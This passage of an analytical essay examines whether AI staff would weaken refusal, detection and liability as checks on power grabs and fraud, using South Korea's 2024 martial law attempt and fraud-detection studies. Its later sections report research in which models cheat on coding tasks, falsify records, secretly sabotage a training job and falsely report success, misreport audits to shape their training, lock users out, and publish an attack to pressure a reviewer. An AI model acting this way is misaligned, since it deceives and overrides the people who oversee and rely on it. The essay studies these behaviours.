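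Models are least reliable at refusing to help people who seek power, the case in which *Law-Following AI* calls most strongly for refusal. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in taking power from others. The models refused 23.6% of the requests overall, with the rate rising from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would. These results suggest that many models would help with the early, legal-looking stages of a coup. They do not show that most would help with the coup itself, because the requests named no unlawful method, some ambitions of this kind are legitimate, such as wanting a rival's job, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning.

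An army needs an AI that can tell a lawful strike from an unlawful one, and military tests show that a high refusal rate does not demonstrate that ability. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites research in which most models refused more than 90% of requests that openly violated the laws of war. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that newer models' refusal rates on military questions had little relation to how well they followed those laws when they answered. Commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because of the subject.

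A developer can also change a model's conduct in a single release. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether successive models cheated on coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, cheated in 70% of 60 attempts, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, in 1.7%. No human workforce could become that much more honest in two months, but a developer could make a model less honest just as quickly.

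Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If five irreplaceable people each had an independent 20% chance of refusing, they would stop about two plans in three. Five copies of an AI given the same order would tend to decide alike, so they might stop little more than one plan in five. If the model did refuse, the principal could try another, and the 2026 tests suggest that a more obedient one would be easy to find.

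## South Korea, 2024 to 2026: both checks applied to one attempt to seize power

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. Some officers refused his unlawful orders, but many obeyed. The attempt to seize power collapsed within hours, and the courts have been trying the people behind it since.

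### The night by the clock

Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demands it. The outcome depended on whether enough lawmakers could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop them.

Some of the soldiers were coming by helicopter and needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. Won (2025) describes in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance three times, first at 22:46, because the callers would not clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters reached parliament at 23:40. Won estimates that the refusals delayed them by 40 minutes, which gave lawmakers 73 minutes instead of 33 to get to the building before the first landing.

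At 01:02 the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Press reports sometimes confuse the two events. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026), for example, puts the vote six hours after the declaration.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the parliament building, which stands on an island in the Han River. He told his troops to wait for further instructions and not to cross the bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd, responded passively, according to Won. Kim later testified that soldiers have a duty to obey only when their mission is to defend the nation and its people.

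Military lawyers objected more openly. Yeo In-hyung, who led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, ordered troops to seize servers from the National Election Commission. His legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues told him the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. She added that a search without a specific criminal allegation would produce illegally collected evidence. In the army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised that the declaration was unconstitutional and that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was therefore illegal. Won reports that the 1st Corps sent no troops, while other corps did.

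Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to help the military arrest the people on a list. Hong did not carry out the order because it made no sense to him.

### The people who obeyed

Many others followed orders. The Asia Business Daily's *Min Hyungbae*, an article on an early reform bill, reports that soldiers stormed both parliament and the election commission. So the seven lawyers' objection did not keep troops out of the commission, even though a whole office had objected together, which never happened at WorldCom.

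Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, sent police to parliament as ordered. But he did not cooperate with an order to arrest lawmakers there, or with another to locate the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received.

These accounts give no refusal rate to compare with Milgram's or Browning's, because Won names those who refused but doesn't count everyone who received an order. The accounts may also overstate how much some officers resisted, since anyone who had moved slowly that night had good reason to call it resistance after the attempt failed. Kim Moon-sang's refusals are more convincing than most because they caused a measurable delay.

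Kim also had an easier decision than the lawyers. He only had to judge whether the callers had given a proper reason for the flight, not whether martial law was constitutional. David Schneeman had also asked for a reason at WorldCom, but his superiors could book the entry elsewhere. The helicopters needed Kim's approval, so his refusal delayed the plotters but did not stop them.

### Why the attempt failed

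Kim's 40-minute delay cannot fully explain why the troops failed to prevent the vote, since the helicopters still landed 82 minutes before it. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* credits lawmakers and ordinary citizens, who barricaded the entrances and blocked the soldiers.

Barricades of furniture and unarmed people work only against soldiers who are unwilling to shoot. Won writes that the troops broke windows and furniture but tried to avoid violence and never fired. The soldiers at the gates may have been following instructions, since the trial court took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and the direct use of force when it later sentenced Yoon. They may also have held back out of their own reluctance, or for both reasons, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which.

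Poor planning also helped. The same court found that the plan was not highly sophisticated. A more careful plotter would have arranged the airspace clearance in advance, or at least given the callers a plausible story. Refusals like Kim's are most effective when a plan leaves little time for delays.

These explanations partly depend on each other. Citizens, like lawmakers, needed time to reach parliament, so delaying the helicopters probably meant a larger crowd. It is reasonable to conclude that the refusals made the vote more likely. It is uncertain whether parliament would have lost without them, and crediting only what Won calls the "hidden heroes" overstates the evidence.

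If an obedient AI had managed Seoul's airspace, it would presumably have approved the first request, and the troops could have landed at about 23:00. A developer could easily give such a system Kim's rule that every flight must state its purpose, but the rule would not have stopped a caller who lied. Replacing the soldiers at the gates with AI would have mattered more, because the crowd could rely on the soldiers' reluctance to hurt people, but could have relied on AI only if it had similar limits.

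### The courts' timetable

Parliament impeached Yoon on December 14, 2024, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on April 4, 2025. Investigators arrested him on January 15, 2025, a court released him on March 7, and he returned to detention on July 10, according to 이 (2026), in *[일지]12·3 비상계엄 선포부터 尹 '일반이적' 2심 선고까지*, a chronology from the news agency Newsis.

The criminal court took longer, convicting Yoon of leading an insurrection on February 19, 2026, more than 14 months after the declaration, and sentencing him to life in prison. Yoon had argued that the opposition's repeated impeachments and budget cuts had made governing impossible, and that martial law was an emergency measure to break the deadlock. According to Just Security, the judges answered that the executive and the legislature must settle such conflicts through the procedures in the constitution and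 the laws.

The judges also decided that a president can commit insurrection. Declaring martial law is a constitutional power, but a president who uses it to stop parliament from working is not immune. They held that the leader of an insurrection can be responsible for all of it, even without directing every act. Yoon received the heaviest sentence of all the defendants, whereas the president in Justice Sotomayor's hypothetical would be immune.

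| Defendant | Position | Judgment in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life in prison |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defense minister | 30 years |
| Noh Sang-won | Former defense intelligence commander | 18 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years |
| Mok Hyun-tae | Head of parliament's security guard | 3 years |
| Kim Yong-gun | Retired military police colonel | Acquitted |
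| Yoon Seung-young | Senior police investigations official | Acquitted |

Cho Ji-ho received a long sentence for his part in the blockade, even though he had refused some of the orders he was given. The court acquitted two men because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of the plan to subvert the constitutional order and agreed to it. Requiring this proof is a fair protection for subordinates, but it also means that a leader who tells them less makes them harder to convict.

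Former prime minister Han Duck-soo's case has raised the standard of proof further. 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, a review of the trials by the news agency News1, reports that the first court sentenced him to 23 years and an appeal court reduced this to 15. The appeal court held that he had not committed a crime by failing to restrain the president at the cabinet meeting before the declaration.

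On November 19, 2026, the Supreme Court sent Han Duck-soo's case back for another hearing. It required strict proof that Han had meant to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. It also rejected his conviction for helping to create the appearance of a proper cabinet meeting. The governing Democratic Party responded by campaigning to impeach the chief justice. In a separate case, a trial court acquitted Choo Kyung-ho, who led Yoon's party in parliament on the night of the declaration.

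Yoon's own appeal against the insurrection conviction is still undecided. 장 (2026), in *尹 '내란 우두머리' 2심 내년 1월 26일 선고*, reports that the Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal paused while Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun tried unsuccessfully to have the judges replaced. Kim also asked to replace the judges who were considering his request, and that failed too.

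Yoon is a defendant in nine cases, two of which are final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of the martial law cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The charges included obstructing his own arrest. In November his acquittal on a perjury charge became final.

### An operation that nobody stopped

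A third case concerns events before the declaration. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, and a trial court sentenced him to 30 years. On December 4, 2026, an appeal court cut this to 23 years, gave Kim Yong-hyun the same sentence and gave Yeo In-hyung 10 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The appeal judges said the crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual damage to the country's military interests, a narrower reading than the trial court's, but they still called the operation "highly reprehensible".

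Refusal did not prevent these flights. The soldiers who launched the drones would have had little way of knowing why the president wanted them over Pyongyang. Unlike an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, which looks wrong to the person who receives it, an order to fly over an enemy capital can look like ordinary military work. Liability is a better check on this second kind of order because investigators can work out its purpose afterwards. The court gave the drone commander, Kim Yong-dae, a suspended sentence of two and a half years.

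### What the threat of punishment did

The only sentences for leading an insurrection in South Korea are death and life imprisonment. Even these penalties did not deter Yoon, and one likely reason is that a successful seizure of power protects the people who carry it out from trial.

The arrest plans show how that protection could have worked. The charges against Yoon name three of the intended targets: the speaker of parliament, the leader of Yoon's own party, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025. The list that Cho Ji-ho received included judges. If the police and the intelligence service had carried out those arrests, parliament might not have been able to impeach Yoon, and the remaining judges would have had good reason to be afraid. The trials took place because the attempt had failed, partly as a result of the refusals.

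Soldiers who refused orders also gave evidence later. Kim Hyung-ki testified at the impeachment trial about the orders he had received, much as Maples and Dursi did after My Lai.

But the attempt's failure has also given Yoon a defense. The trial court defined insurrection partly by an intention to paralyze parliament for a substantial period. In his final statement to the appeal court, Yoon argued that a blockade lasting less than a day cannot prove such an intention. He also pointed out that the soldiers and police had not used violence on citizens or lawmakers. The trial court had already treated the lack of violence as a reason not to sentence him to death. There was no violence partly because some soldiers held back, so their restraint may have led to a lighter sentence for Yoon, who had sent them.

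Punishment at least kept Yoon from trying again, and future presidents now know that martial law offers no immunity. That warning would be stronger if they could not hope for a pardon. In February 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a bill to forbid presidential pardons for insurrection and treason (Song, 2026, *In South Korea, critics argue proposed bill curbing presidential pardon powers*). Yoon's former party walked out of the meeting. Critics argue that the bill is unconstitutional because the constitution gives the president the power to pardon.

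### A legal right to refuse

Parliament amended the Martial Law Act in July 2025 to correct procedural failings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* (2025). Giving officials and soldiers a right to refuse unlawful orders has proved harder.

In November 2025 the government proposed removing the civil servants' duty to "obey the official orders of their superiors", and it planned to send the bill to parliament by the end of the year. Hwang (2025) explains in *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* that officials would instead work under their superiors' guidance and supervision. They could refuse an instruction if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was unlawful, and their agency could not discipline them or deny them promotion for doing so. The Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction* reports that the 1949 law gave officials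 a right to express an opinion about orders, but the military removed it in 1963. It argues that a new clause would probably not quickly change offices where staff are used to deferring and avoiding responsibility.

The proposal for soldiers set a stricter standard for refusal. They would have to obey "legitimate orders" but could refuse a "clearly unlawful" one without harm to their careers. That standard is close to international law's test of manifest illegality. It might not have covered a refusal by Kim Moon-sang at 22:46, since he knew only that the callers had not explained their flight. An air controller in his position would need an ordinary rule that allows refusal of incomplete requests.

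The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine* reports the objections of Yoo Yong-won, a lawmaker from Yoon's former party. He argues that soldiers cannot stop to debate orders when a second's delay may be fatal. He also thinks the word "legitimate" is too vague and that judging legality is too heavy a burden for subordinates. He says the United States uses legal procedures to determine afterwards whether an order was lawful. He would prefer harsher punishment for commanders who give illegal orders, and better audits and training.

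Yoo proposes relying on liability instead of refusal, but in December 2024 the law already threatened the leader of an insurrection with death or life imprisonment, and this did not prevent the attempt. It also left parliament almost no room to make the punishment harsher. There is more room to punish the commanders below the president, and the long sentences of 2026 may make them more cautious, but they too would hope to escape trial by winning. The comparison with the United States is also incomplete, because American soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders before any court has considered them.

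His point about delay is stronger in combat than in domestic operations. On December 3 the soldiers faced lawmakers and citizens of their own country, and pausing to check an order's legality endangered nobody. Parliament could reduce the risk to command by limiting the right of refusal to orders against civilians at home, but this would leave soldiers unprotected if they refused to commit a war crime abroad.

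The defense ministry has since become more cautious. In November 2025 it supported a right to refuse clearly illegal orders, but its revised text of February 2026 included language letting soldiers object when they disputed an order's legality. By June 2026 it was considering a procedure in which soldiers would first object, so that someone could assess the order, and could then refuse it in specific cases. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, adds that the ministry might list the kinds of orders soldiers could refuse, including those connected with an illegal declaration of martial law.

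A right to object can still be useful because an assessment takes time, and a delay of 40 minutes mattered in 2024. The right's value would depend on who made the assessment and how quickly a commander could override it. The ministry was considering whether to leave the detailed procedure to a presidential decree. If it did, a president planning to misuse the army could rewrite the procedure before giving the order.

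## Whether the wrong is found out

Yoon declared martial law although he risked a death sentence, probably because he expected to win and never stand trial. An executive who falsifies accounts usually just hopes that nobody will notice. Liability can restrain that executive only if someone is likely to discover the fraud. AI members could make discovery more likely, which would partly make up for the loss of refusals, or less likely, which would weaken liability as well.

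### Certainty against severity

Nagin's 2017 review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a 50% chance of two years in prison would deter people more than a 10% chance of ten years, although the expected penalty is one year in both cases.

Nagin relies on five studies. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two convictions for serious crimes with 25 years or more in prison for a third. These people were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one such conviction, but the long sentences probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, much harsher federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida face heavier punishment once they turn 18, yet their offending barely changed at that point. A national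 survey of young men found no convincing change either. The clearest success was an experiment on unpaid fines, in which the threat of even a short stay in jail made people pay because it was imminent and close to certain.

Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, but lengthening a long one adds little deterrence. One explanation is that an arrest can cost people their friends' respect and their social and economic standing, whatever sentence follows. Both the executive who orders a fraud and the accountant or official who carries it out have these things to lose, but if an AI carries it out, only the executive does.

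Other reviews broadly agree. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to harsher sentences, although it described the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity third. Nagin is less sure about speed, since people may want to get a prison sentence over with but would always rather pay a fine later.

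*Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025) argues that most research overlooks how the certainty, severity and speed of punishment interact. The point matters for officials with immunity, because detection alone would not deter them.

Most research on deterrence concerns street crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither laws nor punishments had a significant effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policies did, especially those with consistent inspections, but the results varied between studies. Combinations of several measures had the most consistent effect. Inspections take a lot of skilled labor, so AI could make them cheaper.

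### How much fraud stays hidden

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate their number. Andersen was an accounting firm that audited about one in five large American listed companies. In late 2001 a scandal at Enron, an energy company it audited, destroyed its reputation, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did investors who bet on falling share prices and journalists.

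The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. Suppose frauds emerged at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would expose one fraud in three.

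| Type of misconduct | Cases that emerged | Estimated share that normally emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct in SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate is that 33% of misconduct is found, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This estimate combines the top two rows, which cover the misconduct that new auditors were most likely to find. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10% of large companies committing securities fraud in an average year, including those that were never caught.

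The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were not already more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and the clients did no worse on any of them after adjusting for size and industry. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, frauds emerged at statistically similar rates in both groups.

Scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds at the Andersen clients. About a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. Assuming that scrutiny exposed every fraud therefore makes the estimate of the normal detection rate too high. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal rate would be about 27%.

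A more serious limitation is that the companies settled these cases before any court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. The figures also come from listed companies, which have to publish audited accounts, so they are weak evidence about secret government operations. Even so, an executive who commits fraud with a human staff seems to have a better than even chance of getting away with it. AI would therefore replace a system of detection that already misses most frauds.

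### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, searching about 800 news articles for each to find out who had exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees come across evidence in their normal work, whereas most outsiders have to go looking for it.

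Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The employees who won such claims received $46.7 million on average. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, although the gap remained when the economists adjusted for some of these differences.

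*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) reports that the SEC's own whistleblower reward program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total does not show how many of the cases the SEC would have found without a tip.

People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it at work. In the 2009 study, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Beri found harm to careers in 43% to 57% of 30 cases. Legal protection may not be enough to overcome this. The economists found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections had any effect, but their data ended in 2004, only two years after Congress passed the act.

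These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fewer frauds would come to light if AI replaced a company's employees. If 33 frauds in 100 come to light and employees expose 17% of those, about 27 would come to light without them. Using the share from health care, about 20 would. This may overstate the loss, because someone else would have discovered some of the frauds that employees reported. It may also understate the loss, because employees tip off journalists and answer auditors' questions, and the resulting discoveries are credited to others.

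### What AI could hide

A reward or plea bargain would not get an AI member of a criminal enterprise to talk, because it has no use for either. *Law-Following AI* adds that AI henchmen would lack the impulsiveness that often puts such enterprises at risk.

The Lawfare scholars expect officials to notice that AI systems do not leak and to give them the most controversial work. Automating just a tenth of a government's work could then hide much of its wrongdoing, because human employees would have little to report if that tenth included every illegal operation. The scholars also fear that nobody could trace an AI's acts to the government, which would make wrongdoing even harder to detect.

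AI can also destroy evidence that people have created. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study written partly by Anthropic employees, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a fictional scenario in which Marcus, a founder closing his company, had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide this from his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked, but refused to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved it.

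The researchers ran the story 20 times with each model. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These results show that the choice of model can determine whether evidence survives. The researchers had searched for situations in which models misbehave, so the results do not show how often a real company's AI would falsify records.

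A crime may go undiscovered even if an AI refuses to help hide it. In Rivasseau's test with the violent bank executive, the models declined to delete the evidence in 55 of 160 runs, but in 39 of those they made no attempt to report the crime or help the victim. In such cases, the executive could still delete the messages personally.

### Records, identifiers and audits

AI agents could also leave much more evidence than human staff do. People give orders aloud and forget what they said, whereas an AI agent's log can preserve every order it receives. With such a log, prosecutors could have shown what Sullivan asked for without Vinson's testimony.

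The software that runs the agent has to keep the log, because an agent's own account of its work may be false. In another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project it had objected to, and it secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it planted a file that made a training job ineffective and then reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the job had used the approved files. Anyone who checked the computer's records would have seen the planted file.

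Some companies already monitor their AI agents. In a report on the risks from its own systems, Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming agent. Such monitoring can catch a dishonest employee, but it is of little use against executives who control it.

An identifier would link an agent's actions to the person or company that deployed it, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. Anyone planning a crime would want to remove the identifier, so identifiers would work best where other people can turn away an agent that has none. For example, a bank could refuse to make payments for an unidentified agent. The victim of a hack has no chance to turn the agent away, so identifiers would do little about the secret government attacks that worry the Lawfare scholars.

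Automated audits could do more. A human auditor usually checks a sample of transactions, whereas an AI could compare every entry with the invoices. In a 2023 study, Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud at American listed companies cost $254 billion in 2004, and cited an estimate of $19.9 billion a year for complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They calculated that the act would have to prevent about one fraud in ten to be worth its cost. By the same reasoning, cheaper audits would be worthwhile even if they prevented a smaller share of frauds.

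But an AI auditor may misreport what it sees. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 records of an AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the AI had complied. The right answer was always no. When the researchers said that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. Claude's error rate fell to 3.3% when they said instead that a "yes" would be used to discourage compliance.

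The researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance, so an AI auditing ordinary invoices would probably be more reliable. A stricter definition of compliance also cut Opus 4.8's error rate to 6.7%. A regulator could reduce the problem further by not telling the AI what will happen to the people or systems it audits, and by checking its findings with another developer's model.

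### AI that reports its principal

Some models have reported wrongdoing without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed how Claude Opus 4 behaved in tests where it encountered egregious wrongdoing and had been told to take initiative. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press*. The software developer Willison published a similar trial, in which a model wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about a fictional company concealing at least 12 deaths.

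This behavior is inconsistent. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a model asked to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to watch and target the population. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused to continue and sometimes just improved the text. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent in the story about Marcus. In one run it sent details of the payment to the lawyer handling the closure, then warned investors after Marcus had told it to stop.

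A principal who could not predict whether an AI would report a fraud might hesitate to order one. But developers treat such reports as a fault. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and Lynch and colleagues conclude that under both the Spec and Claude's constitution, a model should decline the order rather than report it. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, by astrangeattractor, quotes Anthropic describing such reporting by Claude Opus 4.7 as unintended. As developers get better at removing this behavior, principals will have less reason to fear that their AI will report them.

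The developers have good reason to be cautious. Suppose an AI reads a million company documents, 100 of which reveal a fraud. If it reports 90 of those and one in every thousand harmless documents, investigators will receive 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, some of which would accuse innocent people. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a volunteer rejected computer code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision. An AI's accusation therefore needs checking like any other.

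Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* asks what a company's compliance officer should do with a report from an AI agent. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests training models to investigate before they report. In its example, an AI notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, which could be sabotage. It then finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report.

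The essay argues that AI companies should give their models official channels for reporting misconduct, but acknowledges that a company has little incentive to do so and could sabotage the channel. Reporting directly to a regulator would avoid the risk of sabotage, but it might reveal confidential information and would send the regulator every false alarm.

### Who holds the records

People can still expose wrongdoing by AI if they can see what its principal told it to do. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, tested this with a version of the die-rolling experiment in which cheating took money from a charity. Principals asked for more cheating from AI than from people. The researchers then recruited 300 observers, who could flag an instruction at a small cost. Flagging it took away the principal's gain and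 gave the money to the charity.

Observers flagged an instruction more often the more dishonest it was, whether the principal had addressed a person or an AI. Principals gave AI more dishonest instructions, so observers flagged those principals more often, and this canceled all of the extra harm from delegating to AI. Real whistleblowers risk far more than these observers did, and they rarely get to read the instruction itself, which the experiment showed to everyone.

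An AI's log could put real observers in the same position, but only if the principal cannot withhold or alter it. Marcus could have his own spreadsheet changed, but the lawyer in the story planned to recalculate the payments from bank statements, which Marcus did not control. Similarly, frauds at Andersen's clients emerged after outsiders with their own reputations to protect began examining the books.

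Who controls the records probably matters more than how much the AI records. If the principal holds the only copy, replacing employees with AI removes witnesses without providing a dependable substitute, so the detection rate would probably fall below one in three. If an outside body receives a copy while the AI is working, investigators could have better evidence than any accountant's memory, and the rate could rise well above one in three. Someone would still have to examine the logs, and cheap automated audits would help most with that.

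Legislatures can impose the second arrangement on companies, which already have to open their accounts to auditors. The executive branch, however, would hold its own logs and could classify them. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, could demand access, but the Lawfare scholars count mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American government. Congress or a court would need its own copy of the logs and staff cleared to read them.

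## Whether the penalty gets past the company or the office

Even when investigators trace a fraud to the executive who ordered it, someone else may bear the penalty. The company may pay a fine and protect its managers, or it may have no money left to pay it. Officials also have protections, such as immunity and pardons. These rules have legitimate purposes, but they lower the expected penalty for anyone deciding whether to order wrongdoing.

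### Companies with little to lose

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. Without it, few people would buy shares in companies they could not supervise. But a company with few assets has little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a company with assets of 10 runs AI agents that have a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, but the company can lose only its assets, so it expects to pay 1. It would not spend 4 on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent an expected harm of 10. Raising the damages to 200 would make no difference, because the company already could not pay 100.

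A rich company can get similar protection by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi personally sued a shareholder in ten taxi companies, including the one that owned the cab. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance, $10,000. New York's highest court ruled that splitting a business into thinly funded companies was not enough to make him personally liable. The pedestrian would have had to show that he was running the business as an individual, for example by moving money in and out of the companies as he pleased.

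American courts sometimes set limited liability aside, mostly when owners have treated a company's money as their own or used the company to deceive people. The company's lack of assets counts against the owner but rarely decides the case alone. AI could make the taxi owner's arrangement much cheaper to copy. A company that needs no drivers or clerks costs little more than its registration fee, so a business could put each of its AI agents in a separate company.

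Limited liability protects investors from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own wrongdoing. An owner who tells an AI to falsify accounts is personally liable for the fraud, however little the company owns. Limited liability gives more protection to an owner who only sets a profit target and lets the AI find a way to meet it.

A 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, made some parent companies less likely to have to pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the affected subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic emissions, apparently because they invested less in controlling them. The increase was modest, but the subsidiaries still had to obey environmental regulations, and an AI company might not face equivalent rules.

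### Who pays for an executive's mistakes

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company indemnify an executive, which means paying the executive's legal bills and often damages and fines too. The executive must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers some claims that they cannot pay themselves.

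The insurance generally excludes deliberate fraud, but many policies apply the exclusion only after a final court judgment. Executives therefore have a strong reason to settle before a court decides whether they lied. Injured shareholders also have a reason to settle, because they could lose the insurance money if the court finds fraud.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of listed companies, meaning those who were not employees, had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. In one of them, former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million of their own money after the pension fund leading the lawsuit insisted on it. Outside directors seldom commit fraud, so the count is not evidence that executives who do commit it avoid paying as easily.

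Companies argue that capable people would not serve as directors if they could lose their homes over one honest mistake. That is a good reason to insure directors against liability for carelessness, but a poor one for covering deliberate wrongdoing. A settlement, however, often leaves it unclear which occurred.

### Settlements without defendants

Prosecutors who could charge a company often make an agreement with it instead. The company pays, promises to reform and usually cooperates, and the prosecutors drop the charges or never file them. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examined the agreements that American federal prosecutors made between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and most of those people were middle managers, not senior officers.

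Not all of the other two-thirds involved a guilty executive who went unpunished, and sometimes prosecutors cannot prove what any one person knew. Even so, an executive who expects the company to settle can reasonably expect to avoid trial.

In a later example, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about software on the 737 Max, after two crashes of that model had killed 346 people. The company agreed with prosecutors to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors also charged one of the pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but they reached a new one with the company in 2025, and a judge dismissed the case against it that November.

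American policy became more lenient towards companies in 2025. In February President Trump paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, and in June the Justice Department resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines. In May the department promised not to prosecute companies that report their own wrongdoing, cooperate fully and repair the harm, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It also told prosecutors to prioritize charging individuals.

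This exchange could work well for companies run largely by AI, since the company may hold the only logs that show who gave an order. Leniency would give it a reason to hand them over. But if prosecutors accept the company's report and then charge nobody, the policy spares the company and no one else is punished.

### Volkswagen

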